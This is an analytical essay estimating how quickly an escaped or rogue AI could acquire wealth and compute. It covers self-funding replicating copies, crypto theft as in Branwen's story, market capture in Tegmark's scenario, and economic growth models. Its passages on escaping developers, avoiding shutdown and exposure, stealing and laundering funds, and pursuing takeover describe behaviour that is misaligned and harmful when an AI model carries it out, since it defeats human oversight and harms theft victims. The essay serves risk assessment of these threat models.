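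The commenter gave no source for the estimate. A summary of Odd Lots' *How the Speed of a Trade Got Down* (2026), a podcast interview with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, puts the price gaps behind the race for speed at single-digit billions of dollars a year. That is the same order of magnitude as the commenter's figure, though it could be several times higher. The summary is weak support because it isn't based on company accounts and covers only part of what fast traders do. They also make money by standing ready to buy and sell all day at slightly different prices. The commenter's figure may be about right for the money available in the speed race, but it is too narrow to be an upper limit on what an AI could make in financial markets.

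Even so, $1 billion to $2 billion a year is $2.7 million to $5.5 million a day, well above the Omega Team's ceiling on Mechanical Turk. An AI with the whole market would make its first billion dollars in six to twelve months. The commenter considered this trivial because they set the bar for taking over the world at a quarter of gross world product. With a lower bar, the income would be more significant. The main difficulty is getting the whole market. With 1% of it, the AI would make $10 million to $20 million a year and need 50 to 100 years to make $1 billion.

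Tegmark doesn't rely on trading either. The team in his scenario rejects the stock market as a first step, partly because of new regulations on derivatives and partly because it expects much better returns from selling its own products.

Few other sceptics give numbers for earnings. Most figures in the LessWrong thread are about computing, such as an estimate that Google owned 2–3% of the world's servers. When one participant suggested that an AI could grow through a hugely successful business, as Google had, someone replied by asking how such a company would get around anti-monopoly laws. Nobody estimated how large it could become before regulators stepped in. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts that the economy could absorb so many AI workers, but gives no figure for what they could earn.

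Another objection in the thread was a parody set in 1920, in which an AI takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone faster than any human clerk. The commenter argued that the technology behind such an AI would also make ordinary calculating machines possible, and these could do the arithmetic without an AI. This is a good argument against assuming that an AI would have today's markets to itself. It is weaker if one developer gets far ahead and keeps its AI secret, as the Omega Team does.

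### Moving from one full market to the next

An AI that fills one market can enter another while keeping its income from the first, and some of the other markets are much larger. The Rockefeller Foundation's study estimated that online freelancing, which includes programming, design and writing, was worth $1.9 billion in 2013, more than ten times the market for small tasks. It forecast that all online outsourcing would be worth $15 billion to $25 billion in 2020. An AI that took a tenth of that would receive $4 million to $7 million a day, and would take in $1 billion, before costs, in five to eight months.

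How much difference this makes depends on how long each move takes. If an AI fills one new market every τ days and each has a ceiling of C a day, its wealth after t days is roughly

W(t) = C × t² / (2τ)

If each market is worth $1 million a day, the AI would reach $1 billion in about 118 days by filling one a week, or about 245 days by filling one a month, compared with 1,000 days in a single market. But its growth is no longer exponential, because each new market adds the same amount of income. To keep doubling at a steady rate, the AI would have to find ever larger markets or enter more and more of them at once.

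The Omega Team does find larger ones, and Tegmark is fairly careful about the delays:

| Stage in the story | Time after Prometheus starts work | What the team needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, $1 million a day | 2 days | thousands of false accounts, prepared over months |
| Media website opens | 1 week | shell companies, a finished website, staff and advertising |
| $10 million a day | about 5 weeks | an audience |
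| Over $100 million a day | just over 3 months | a much larger audience, in all the major languages |
| News channels | within a year | experienced journalists, and money to lose |
| Much better computer hardware | within 2 years | engineers who can understand, test and build new designs |

Between the second day and the end of the third month of broadcasting, the team's daily income grows a hundredfold. That is one doubling every two weeks, which would be extraordinary for any real company but is more than 40 times slower than the growth at the start of the story.

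The delays get longer as the team depends more on other people. Tegmark says the limiting factor in the engineers' work is "how rapidly people could be guided to understand and build the right things". The first moves look quick partly because the team had set up the shell companies in the preceding months and had the website, marketing plan and press releases ready before it switched Prometheus to making money. An AI that began its preparations on the day it escaped would have to add those months to the schedule.

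A misaligned AI that wanted to escape could move faster in some ways, because it would not share the team's fear of an escape. That fear also keeps the team out of other software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars in the story, and stops it from building robotic factories that Prometheus could run.

A misaligned AI would have more trouble with the jobs that the team doesn't trust Prometheus to do, such as buying advertisements and recruiting employees. The team also hires spokespeople for a Manhattan office to answer journalists who suspect it has a powerful AI, and engineers to build data centres so that its use of rented computers doesn't stand out. One participant in the LessWrong thread thought an AI could already earn money as a freelancer and rent computing with it, but that few financial services would accept a customer who couldn't sign paper documents, which they considered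 a crucial limit. Another imagined an AI running a hundred popular blogs and many freelance careers under different names. That commenter expected the AI to prefer a takeover lasting 50 or even 500 years to the risk of exposure.

The Omega Team isn't in such a hurry to use its money either. By the end of the third month it runs one of the world's largest media businesses, but it begins its main effort to change people's politics only about two years after Prometheus starts work, once audiences trust its news channels. Those channels are free and carry no advertising, so until then they only cost the team money.

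## Rogue copies that rent their own servers

Tegmark's Omega Team spends its first profits on rented computers until the work runs out. A rogue AI could try the same cycle on its own. One copy earns money online, pays for its server, and spends the rest on a second server for a second copy, which then does the same. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Google DeepMind and other AI researchers proposed this threat model in May 2023 and called it self-proliferation. In their version the AI also improves itself in each cycle, but copying alone is enough for exponential growth.

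### The arithmetic of the loop

Suppose each copy earns r in a month and costs c to run, and the copies spend all their income on the next month's servers. Then

N(next month) = N × r / c

This is the same compounding of reinvested profits, counted in copies instead of dollars. The population shrinks if income falls below the running cost. The month is also an assumption, representing the delay between paying for a server and receiving money for the work done on it. If customers paid weekly, the copies could compound about four times as often.

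Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what the running cost has to include. An agent can fund itself over some period if its expected revenue, E[R], satisfies

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and redoing failed work. Redoing failed work can be expensive, because an agent that gets paid for one job in four still has to buy the computing for all four.

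For the total running cost, Qu and colleagues cite a figure of about $1 an hour, or roughly $730 a month, from the developer of a cheap model, MiniMax M2.5. They also mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At $1 an hour, that agent would have cost $168 to run for the week and earned 1.19 times its running cost. This is a very generous estimate because it combines one agent's good week with another system's price. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmarks measure revenue and cost together, so the ratio of income to running cost, the most important number in the loop, is largely a guess.

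They answer the objection that agents can't earn enough by arguing that an agent doesn't need to be profitable at everything or all the time. A narrow line of work or an occasional profitable period would be enough. This is a fair answer about survival, but growth needs a lasting surplus because each new copy also has to find paying customers.

The forum post *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* gives a reason to expect the surplus to rise. Surviving agents would pass better tools and strategies to their descendants, which would become more capable without new training. In the post's story, one agent's descendants number in the thousands "six months later". If the population started at one agent and reached 2,000 in those six months, it grew about 3.5-fold a month. With monthly payments, every copy would have to earn about three and a half times what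 it cost.

Shutdowns further raise the income that copies need. According to Qu and colleagues, the population persists only if new copies start faster than copies can be shut down. If a fraction L of the copies disappears each month, the growth factor becomes (1 − L) × r / c. To keep the population level, income must be at least 1.25 times running cost if a fifth of the copies disappear each month, and at least double if half do.

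The size of the market limits a population of copies just as it limits a single seller. If customers will pay at most M a month in total, the population stops growing at about M / c copies, because each copy then earns only its monthly running cost, c. Mechanical Turk handled around $164,000 a day in 2013. Even if the copies took all of that, it would cover the costs of fewer than 7,000 of them at $24 a day each, and they would make no profit.

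### A million copies by April 2027

Alvin Ånestrand's 2025 *Rogue Replication Timeline*, the branch of *AI 2027* in which people launch most of the rogue AIs, gives dates and numbers for the loop. In the scenario, someone develops the first AI capable of replicating in early 2026, and the release of a capable open model sets off the first wave about six months later. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 rogue copies, of which 70% only earn money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare, 7% have various other goals and 3% are trying to do harm. By April 2027 there are about a million.

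The timeline refers to a separate "Rogue AI Count Forecast" for the level at which the population would level off. It gives no income or running cost per copy for these months, but the growth rate implies a ratio between them. Tenfold growth in five months is 58% a month. If earnings alone pay for that growth and arrive monthly, each copy has to earn about 1.6 times its running cost. The table shows how the required ratio changes with shutdowns and faster payment.

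| Copies lost each month | Income ÷ running cost, paid monthly | Income ÷ running cost, paid weekly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.98 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 3.17 | 1.30 |

The growth looks much less demanding in the right-hand column. A population whose customers pay quickly could achieve it on a margin that many ordinary businesses reach, if it kept finding such customers while growing tenfold.

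However, earnings don't have to pay for everything in the story. States supply the cyberwarfare copies, whose share rises to 25% in early 2027, and a much better model leaks and replaces most of the existing population. But many of the copies that earn money send part of their income to the people who launched them. If they sent a fifth, the monthly ratio would have to be about 2 instead of 1.6.

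The timeline reaches a million copies in less than a year mainly because people release so many at the beginning. Growing tenfold every five months, a single copy that nobody helped would need 30 months to reach that number.

A million copies at $1 an hour would cost $8.8 billion a year. The 2015 World Bank report behind the Mechanical Turk figure forecast $15 billion to $25 billion for all online outsourcing in 2020, so the copies would need revenue equal to between a third and nearly three-fifths of that market just to pay for their servers. They could also work in other markets or turn to crime, and in the story some of them find jobs through a dark-web site for hiring rogue AIs. Ånestrand doesn't expect the growth to go on much longer. He wrote in a comment that AIs of this kind are too large for the population to exceed "a few million instances at most".

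A million copies would not amount to one rich AI either. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the money: each copy keeps its own, all of them share one wallet, or each pays a kind of tax to the developer. They expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear first. A shared wallet comes closest to a single fortune, although whoever controls it can cut off the copies' funding by withdrawing the money. If a misaligned AI did own all million copies, with income at 1.6 times cost, and had them save instead of multiplying, they would put aside about $430 million a month. They would reach $1 billion in a little over two months, but growing to a million copies would take longer.

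### What has happened so far

Both 2026 dates have passed, and nobody has documented a self-funding population of this kind. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote of the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents, meaning ones that pay their own way, copy themselves and adapt when conditions change. Several people have built parts of the loop:

- *OpenLife* (2026) describes agents meant to earn their own upkeep. The first money that one of them made outside its assigned tasks was $5, on day 85, and the project still subsidised their running costs.
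- *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that rents servers and starts copies of itself on them. The developers tested it on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market before any full-scale live use.
- Sigil Wen, an AI researcher, announced an AI that "earns its own existence" and replicates. Blockworks' *Thursday links* gave the balance of its wallet as 42.17 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. At $1 an hour that would last less than two days.

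Agents on the platform iLands run on token budgets and go dormant when they run out. In July 2026, one of them emailed the philosopher Toby Ord to say that it had earned nothing and had about 31 days left. According to the company's press release, a group of agents pooled tokens to rescue others close to dormancy, and recorded IOUs when the platform limited transfers. Such sharing spreads the risk of failure without raising the group's income.

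A few self-funding copies could exist without anyone having written about them. One participant in a 2026 forum discussion put the chance at 30% but expected any such population to be very small. A hundred thousand copies at $1 an hour each would spend $2.4 million a day, and some of their suppliers or customers would probably have noticed. A late start would refute the timeline's dates but not its growth rate, and Ånestrand wrote the scenario mainly to start a debate.

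### The 2024 debate about stopping them

That debate had begun a year earlier, when Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that people concerned with AI risk were neglecting AIs that could copy themselves and adapt in the wild. He thought the world was approaching a point of no return and wanted a nonproliferation treaty.

In the replies, people disagreed most sharply about whether rogue AIs could be stopped from renting compute. One sceptic thought it would be hard to stop them from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute, and that copies would be easier to find as their number grew. A second participant, who was more worried, answered that many advanced chips were already spread around the world untracked and that some countries would keep their rules lax. A third said they had rented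 24 H100s the week before without an identity check. The second participant compared rogue AIs to insurgencies and hacker networks, which governments struggle to eliminate completely even with great effort.

But the same defender said explicitly that they were not claiming rogue AIs could get 5% of the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI, or match a well-funded company. They expected the world to shut rogue AIs out of most of the supply, and thought the AIs' position would get worse as governments and manufacturers took more care over new chips. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027 projects that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027. Renting 5% of that capacity at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost $88 billion a year, about half of what the generative AI industry was earning in mid-2026. Rogue AIs would struggle to pay that much even if every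 supplier were willing to rent to them.

Ånestrand's scenario would need a much smaller share of the chip stock. One participant roughly estimated that a very large model might need 160 H100s and could produce about 15,000 tokens a second on them, enough to run 300 copies at 50 tokens a second each. At that rate, a million copies would need around 530,000 chips, or 1% of the stock that the *Compute Forecast* implies for April 2027, and three million would need under 3%.

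Sharing chips like this also makes it harder to start small. At $2 an hour per chip, the 160 chips cost $320 an hour. That is just over $1 for each of 300 copies, but a single copy would have to pay all of it. If every copy earned $2 an hour, the group would lose money until it had 160 members. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) attributes a population threshold for takeoff to collaboration between agents. A lone copy could avoid this expense by using a smaller model, which would probably earn less, or by paying another company for each token, though that company could refuse to serve it.

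Another reply to Segerie raised a problem for the income side, although its author meant it as a reason for more alarm. An agent that can pay for itself can presumably make a profit for an owner, so people would start companies to run such agents before any agent operated on its own. Those companies could sign long contracts for cheaper servers. Rogue copies doing lawful work would have to match the companies' prices, and the surplus that pays for new copies would shrink towards nothing.

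Both sides may be right, because rogue copies could survive without growing in number. If the effort to shut copies down increases with the trouble they cause, a small population can persist while a large one can't. With income at 1.6 times cost, the population stops growing once about 37% of the copies disappear each month. In the 2026 forum discussion, one participant predicted that a self-replicating agent nobody could eradicate would be on the internet by the end of the year but would make almost no difference to anyone's daily life.

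Some of the sceptics thought rogue AIs would fall behind anyway, since they would have far less compute than the leading companies. That disadvantage would matter less if governments slowed those companies down. The sceptics replied that a world able to agree on a slowdown could also restrict the rogue AIs. One defender still thought that capable rogue AIs might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work, whether or not they ever became rich.

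### Growing faster than the competition

Rogue copies would be far outnumbered by AIs working for people, so their growth relative to those AIs also matters. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a model of two competing pools of AI labour, one that cooperates with human oversight and one that doesn't. Both pools work on building the next generation of AI. The model doesn't include wages or rents, but it shows how much the outcome depends on a few rates.

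In EleutherAI's central case, cooperative and uncooperative AI reproduce equally well, but cooperative work also accidentally produces some uncooperative AI, which the group calls leakage. The uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that the group somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. The share falls to just below 10% if leakage is halved, if uncooperative AI is about 30% worse at reproducing itself, or if detection and repair are three to six times as effective. All three changes are within the group's range of uncertainty.

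In the fastest failures, the uncooperative share passes 20% about five months after AI contributes as much as people do to AI development, compared with roughly 1.4 years on the median failing path. But these failures happen inside the companies that build AI, using their chips, and the uncooperative systems don't have to earn money. EleutherAI lists autonomous replication among the channels whose "reproduction numbers" researchers still need to measure.

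For copies that rent their own servers and reinvest monthly, that number is (1 − L) × r / c. The *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, or 7% a month. A rogue population that grows more slowly will have a shrinking share of that compute, even as its numbers rise. If the blogging agent, with an r / c of 1.19, loses a tenth of its copies each month, its population grows at almost exactly the same 7% a month.

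## Large thefts in place of earnings

The shortest published timelines have the AI steal its money, because theft can be much faster than earning. A population of rogue copies that grows 7% a month takes about ten months to double, while a thief can become rich in an afternoon and needs no customers. Theft is also less limited by the size of the market, because a thief can take what people have saved over years, not just what they spend each day.

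### Several hundred million dollars in a weekend

The clearest example is the 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen. An AI escapes from the company that is training it and, on a Friday, steals from a new cryptocurrency valued at a few billion dollars. On Saturday, traders and the currency's developers work out what happened, but by then the AI has cashed out. On Sunday it has several hundred million dollars and is spending $50 million an hour on rented compute. When the money runs low, it steals another half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency from a game company that won't notice for a week.

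At that rate, $300 million lasts six hours and $900 million lasts 18. The second theft pays for ten more hours.

The size of the first theft is plausible for the story. The AI creates and sells extra coins equal to more than a fifth of the supply. If the whole currency was worth $2 billion to $4 billion, those coins would be worth $400 million to $800 million, but the AI would get less because selling so many pushes the price down. The coin is worthless by the end of the weekend, so the AI can't repeat the theft with the same coin.

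The spending is harder to believe. At $2 per chip per hour, $50 million an hour rents 25 million H100s. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027 implies that the world has the equivalent of about 44 million at the end of 2026, and their owners are already using most of them. Branwen mentions that cloud companies limit new accounts and may want a customer to talk to a sales representative before spending a million dollars, but his AI gets past all of these obstacles in about a day.

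The AI also considers earning the money honestly, by setting up an outsourcing company or trading shares, but decides that "all of that takes time". It hurries because it thinks its makers may have noticed its escape. In the story they haven't, so a stealthy approach over years or even decades would have given it better odds. Branwen calls this the biggest mistake the AI ever makes. The weekend timeline therefore depends on both the AI's ability to steal and its fear of being caught.

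Money also matters only briefly in the story. Renting compute gives the AI more than 100 times what it had before. It then takes over about a billion internet-connected devices, which it uses rent-free and which bring its compute to more than 10,000 times the original amount. Without those devices, it would run out of money within about a day.

### The largest real thefts

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea, and Fortune (2025) put the theft at roughly 40% of the crypto stolen that year. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares North Korea's thefts to what a rogue AI might do.

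The Bybit theft held the record for 20 months. On 29 October 2026, a thief took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange (Roberts, *The $6.3 billion Binance hack*, 2026). TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing firm, attributed the theft to the same North Korean group with "high confidence" (Matthews, *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*, 2026). Elon Musk responded that superintelligent agents would one day carry out such thefts to get money for themselves. A report by Elliptic, another tracing firm, contained no evidence that AI agents made the decisions in this case, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026).

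Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reported that, according to TRM Labs, hackers appeared to have used AI in two thefts in April 2026 totaling almost $600 million. People were still in charge of these thefts and presumably kept the money.

Estimates of yearly losses to crypto hacks vary by source. For 2025, *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) gives $2.51 billion. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted $3.4 billion, including at least $2.02 billion taken by North Korea, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) gives $4.04 billion. Francis puts 2026 losses at $8.74 billion by the start of November. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports a security firm's count of another $268.8 million for November, which brings the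 eleven-month total to about $9 billion.

Binance accounts for about 70% of that. Most thefts are far smaller. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counted 207 in the first half of the year, more than in any earlier six months, with a median loss of about $219,000. An AI would need about 4,600 thefts of that size to collect $1 billion, as many as all crypto thieves combined would commit in eleven years at the record pace. To get $1 billion quickly, it would have to match one of the two largest thefts ever.

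The table shows how long these sums would last if a thief could spend every dollar. The last column uses the 100,000 rogue copies that Ånestrand's scenario has in November 2026, at $1 an hour each.

| Sum | At $50 million an hour | Running 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Second theft in Branwen's story, $500 million | 10 hours | 7 months |
| Bybit, $1.5 billion | 30 hours | 21 months |
| All crypto thefts of 2025, $3.4 billion | 2.8 days | 3.9 years |
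| Binance, $6.3 billion | 5.3 days | 7.2 years |

A large theft could pay to run a big population of copies for years, or cover a few days of the spending in the story.

### From stolen coins to spendable money

Real thieves can't spend everything they steal, and what they can spend reaches them slowly. Three months after the Bybit theft, *Bybit hack update* (Poddar, 2025) reported that investigators had lost track of about $644 million. Another $63 million had been frozen, and nearly $700 million was still circulating. Coinlive's *Bybit Hack Fallout Grows As Over $1.4B In Crypto Still Being Tracked* reported a lower figure for the untraceable part, $386 million, from Bybit's chief executive. Both counts put the frozen share at around 4%.

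The thieves laundered more than $1 billion within six months, according to Elliptic's analysis in Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing*. That averages $5.5 million a day, or about $230,000 an hour, which is less than a two-hundredth of the rate at which the AI spends in Branwen's story. This overstates what the thieves could use. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* predicted that the North Korean government would receive far less than $1.5 billion, because laundering is expensive. The pace was also slow for 2025's thefts as a whole. Global Ledger found that about half of the stolen money was still unspent, and that victims had got back only about 7%.

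The Binance thieves have been less successful. According to Elliptic figures in Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), three weeks after the theft companies and authorities had frozen or seized $2.85 billion, and another $2.35 billion was in wallets linked to the thieves. There were few signs that anyone had turned the money into cash. Tether, which issues a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, froze stolen coins 37 minutes after they arrived on the Ethereum network.

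About 44% of the Binance haul was frozen, roughly ten times Bybit's share. This is partly because most of the Bybit haul was ether, which has no issuer to block it, while the Binance haul included well over $2 billion in dollar-pegged coins whose issuers can block them. Binance itself has recovered little of the money. In early December, The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described the return of $28 million, under half a percent of the loss, as the first major recovery.

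How much faster an AI could launder stolen cryptocurrency depends on what slows the process now. AMBCrypto reports Chainalysis's finding that North Korea's laundering follows a repeated 45-day cycle. If that time goes mostly on human work, an AI could shorten it a great deal, because it could manage thousands of accounts at once without getting tired. It also wouldn't need banknotes if someone would sell it compute for cryptocurrency. But the Wilson Center attributes the friction to law enforcement and the structure of the market. An AI can't do much about either by working harder, since somebody still has to accept the coins and a large amount attracts attention. The evidence fits the Wilson Center's explanation better, because moving coins is already very quick. Global Ledger found that in the fastest case of 2025, the thieves first moved the money two seconds after taking it.

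North Korea also has advantages that a rogue AI would lack. It governs territory where foreign police can't arrest its hackers, and it can wait years to spend the stolen money. An AI on rented servers would have monthly bills and could lose the servers if a supplier learned where the money came from.

### Thefts in simulation

Researchers have measured how much current AI models could steal, using copies of real blockchains so that nobody loses anything. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency without a person approving each payment. Ten models together robbed 207 of the copied contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million.

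The models might have learned about many of those thefts in training. On contracts that thieves robbed after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the best three models together took at most $4.6 million from 19 contracts, with 92% of the money coming from just two. The amount a model can take depends mainly on how much the contract holds.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 contracts in an updated version of the test and took $35 million, much more than the earlier figure. That would pay for 42 minutes of compute in Branwen's story, or run 100,000 copies for 15 days.

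The test conditions favoured the models. In the original test, researchers supplied each contract's source code, gave the models eight attempts of up to an hour, and started them with a million units of the blockchain's own currency. That balance would be worth over $560 million at early December 2026 prices, even in the cheaper of the two currencies involved, so the test doesn't show what an AI with no money could do. No victim could respond, and the models didn't have to launder anything.

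The benchmark also understates the threat by leaving out thefts that depend on deceiving people or obtaining their keys. TRM Labs found that attacks on the systems and credentials controlling people's assets caused about 76% of losses in the first half of 2026, although they were only about 15% of incidents. An AI that was good at these attacks could steal far more than the benchmark suggests.

Both studies report a doubling time for the amount of money that models could take, based on comparing newer models with older ones on the same contracts. Xiao and colleagues found that this amount doubled every 1.3 months over the preceding year, and Cheng and colleagues found a doubling time of 0.7 months for Anthropic's more recent models. Neither figure measures how fast an AI's wealth would grow. Compounding at the 0.7-month rate would turn $1,000 into $1 billion in 14 months, but no AI in either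 study reinvested any money.

Xiao and colleagues ran one test that resembles a business. They had GPT-5 check 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, at a cost of $3,476, and it found two flaws worth $3,694 in simulation, or about $1.06 back for every dollar spent. Money reinvested at this rate would double in a little over 11 rounds, but in a second round on the same contracts, those two would already be empty. Within four days, a real attacker had used one of the flaws to take about $1,000, and someone else rescued the money exposed by the other. Costs have fallen and models have improved since then, which should raise the return for whoever exploits a flaw first, but competitors can use the better models too.

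### One large payment in the growth formula

Suppose an AI has W₁ dollars at time t₁ and steals S, of which it can use a share u. If its money then doubles every d days, its wealth is

W(t) = (W₁ + u × S) × 2^((t − t₁)/d)

If an AI with W₁ dollars steals S dollars and can use a fraction u of them, it skips log₂(1 + uS/W₁) doublings. For example, an AI with $1,000 that stole about $1.5 billion, as the Bybit thieves did, and could use only 5% of it would have $75 million. It would skip 16 of the 20 doublings needed to reach $1 billion. If its money doubled every month, it would get there in under four months instead of 20. Using half the stolen money instead of 5% would skip only about three more doublings.

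A large theft doesn't change d. The AI still needs a profitable business to grow its money after the theft, and without one its balance falls. If it instead steals k times a year, its total after t years is about k × u × S × t, which grows linearly. Theft would compound only if each haul made later thefts larger or more frequent, and if the stock of badly protected money kept pace.

A conspicuous theft could slow the growth of a population of rogue AI copies by more than the stolen money would help it. Bybit announced its loss within hours, according to Schneier on Security's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency*, and the FBI and a US court were pursuing the money from the Binance theft within two weeks. If investigators linked stolen money to rogue copies, they would have a reason to shut copies down and a trail to help find them. Enough shutdowns would stop the population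 growing.

Stolen money is more useful to copies that earn almost enough to cover their costs. If 100,000 copies each cost $1 an hour and earn 90 cents, together they lose about $88 million a year. A usable $1 billion would cover that loss for over 11 years, and in that time better models or cheaper chips might make the copies profitable. Theft could plausibly help a rogue AI this way, but the process would be slow.

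An AI in a hurry would try to spend the money on compute at once, but even the record theft would buy relatively little. If all the money taken from Binance were usable, it would pay for only slightly more than the $5 billion of short-term compute that caused Anthropic's loss in the third quarter of 2026.

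## Growth models in which machines build more machines

Even the proceeds of the largest recorded theft would buy only as much compute as the owners of today's chips will sell. Several growth models describe a world without that limit, in which machines build chips, robots and factories, and these build more of the same. The doubling times in these models apply to whole economies, and an AI wouldn't automatically share in that growth, though the figures are sometimes taken as evidence that an AI could get rich very fast.

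### Computers that replace workers

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), took a standard growth model and let computers do human jobs. Normally a country can't use many more machines than it has people to run them. Once computers can do the work, the economy can produce workers as well as machines. Output then grows each year at the rate

g = (a + γ × p) / (1 − β − γ)

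Here a is the growth of general technology, p is the rate at which computers get cheaper, and β and γ are the weights of ordinary capital and computers in production. Hanson sets a at 1% and β at 0.5, and assumes computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. When computers take over human work, γ rises from 0.02 to 0.27 because it absorbs the weight of labour. Annual growth rises from 4.3% to 45%, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

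Yudkowsky (2013) describes Hanson's result as a doubling time "on the order of months" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Hanson gets below six months only by raising all the weights by 20%, which shrinks the denominator from 0.23 to 0.076. If people keep some jobs, with a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

Most of the growth comes from p, the rate at which computers get cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the formula would give growth of about 4.3%, no faster than before the machines took over. Hanson calls his estimates conservative because faster economic growth doesn't speed up technological progress in his main model. On the other hand, he assumes that capital never wears out and is ready for use as soon as someone pays for it.

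Yudkowsky mentions Hanson's model mainly to distinguish it from his own subject, an AI that makes itself smarter and uses the gain to do so again. The machines in Hanson's model are no smarter than people. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear reaction in which each neutron produces k new ones on average. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first man-made reactor, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. In a bomb, k is far higher. He gives no value of k for AI and leaves the growth rate as an open problem.

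### Automation that pays for more automation

Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tried to put numbers on a feedback loop of this kind. He measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could take over all of them. His model repeats four steps:

1. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do.
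2. AI takes over those tasks, both in the wider economy and in research on chips and software.
3. Output rises, and people spend a growing share of it on chips and research.
4. Better software, cheaper chips and bigger budgets allow a larger training run, after which AI can do more tasks.

Automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), because people move to the tasks that remain. With unlimited AI labour, the multiple could reach 1/(1 − x)³, based on Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining tasks limit output. Automating half of all tasks would therefore make the economy two to eight times as large. Physical equipment also limits output, and he guesses that if AI did all cognitive work but nobody built more machines or buildings, output would rise about sixfold and then stop growing.

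The length of takeoff depends on how much more "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better software) it takes to train an AI that can do all the tasks than one that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, but he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. Human investment alone would close the gap in about 12 years, but AI's contributions to research and output would shorten that to about five.

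He then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, a tenth of them took 0.8 years or less, and a tenth took more than 12.5. The two most important inputs were the computation needed to train an AI that can do everything and the size of the gap. Cutting the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ operations to 10³¹ shortened the median takeoff to 1.7 years. The next most important inputs were how well research can be divided among many workers and how much software improves with more research.

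In the simulations, the median doubling time of world output falls from 21 years a decade before full automation to 2.4 years with two years to go and 0.7 years with one year to go. Davidson thinks this growth is too fast, because the model puts AI to work as soon as it is capable. His own estimate of takeoff also has a median of three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

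Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) has a similar loop but calculates the best level of investment. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of consumption over time. The model assumes that expanding capital quickly costs extra. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner invests heavily in automating their jobs. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the best investment in AI for 2025 came to $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion commitment for OpenAI's Stargate project.

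In GATE's default scenario, world output grows by 23% in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. At that rate, it would double in just over three years. The International Monetary Fund forecasts about a seventh of that growth for the same year. GATE's scenario includes $25 trillion of investment in 2025. That investment did not happen, so the 23% figure is better read as what might have followed if it had.

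### How fast robots could build robots

Chip factories and power stations still have to be built, and Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* how fast machines could build them. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers. This might raise physical output about tenfold as people work better, firms are better run and office staff move into manual jobs. They expect robots that can build more robots to come next, followed eventually by molecular-scale machines.

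The paper estimates the robots' first doubling time in two ways. The first starts from US manufacturing, which produces about half the value of its plant and equipment each year. At that rate, the equipment could reproduce itself in around two years, or one if AI ran the factories much better. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, enough to pay for itself in five months. But at scale the robots would also need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. Allowing for this, and for savings on human labour, also gives about a year. The main text settles on roughly a year, although the appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

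Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks. Part of their evidence is that fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks. Robots would first have to become much easier to make. They estimate that the growth rate will double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three doublings, and the first lasts a year, the doubling time drops below two weeks after 15 doublings, which takes almost six years. Across their full range, the time needed runs from about two years to nearly ten.

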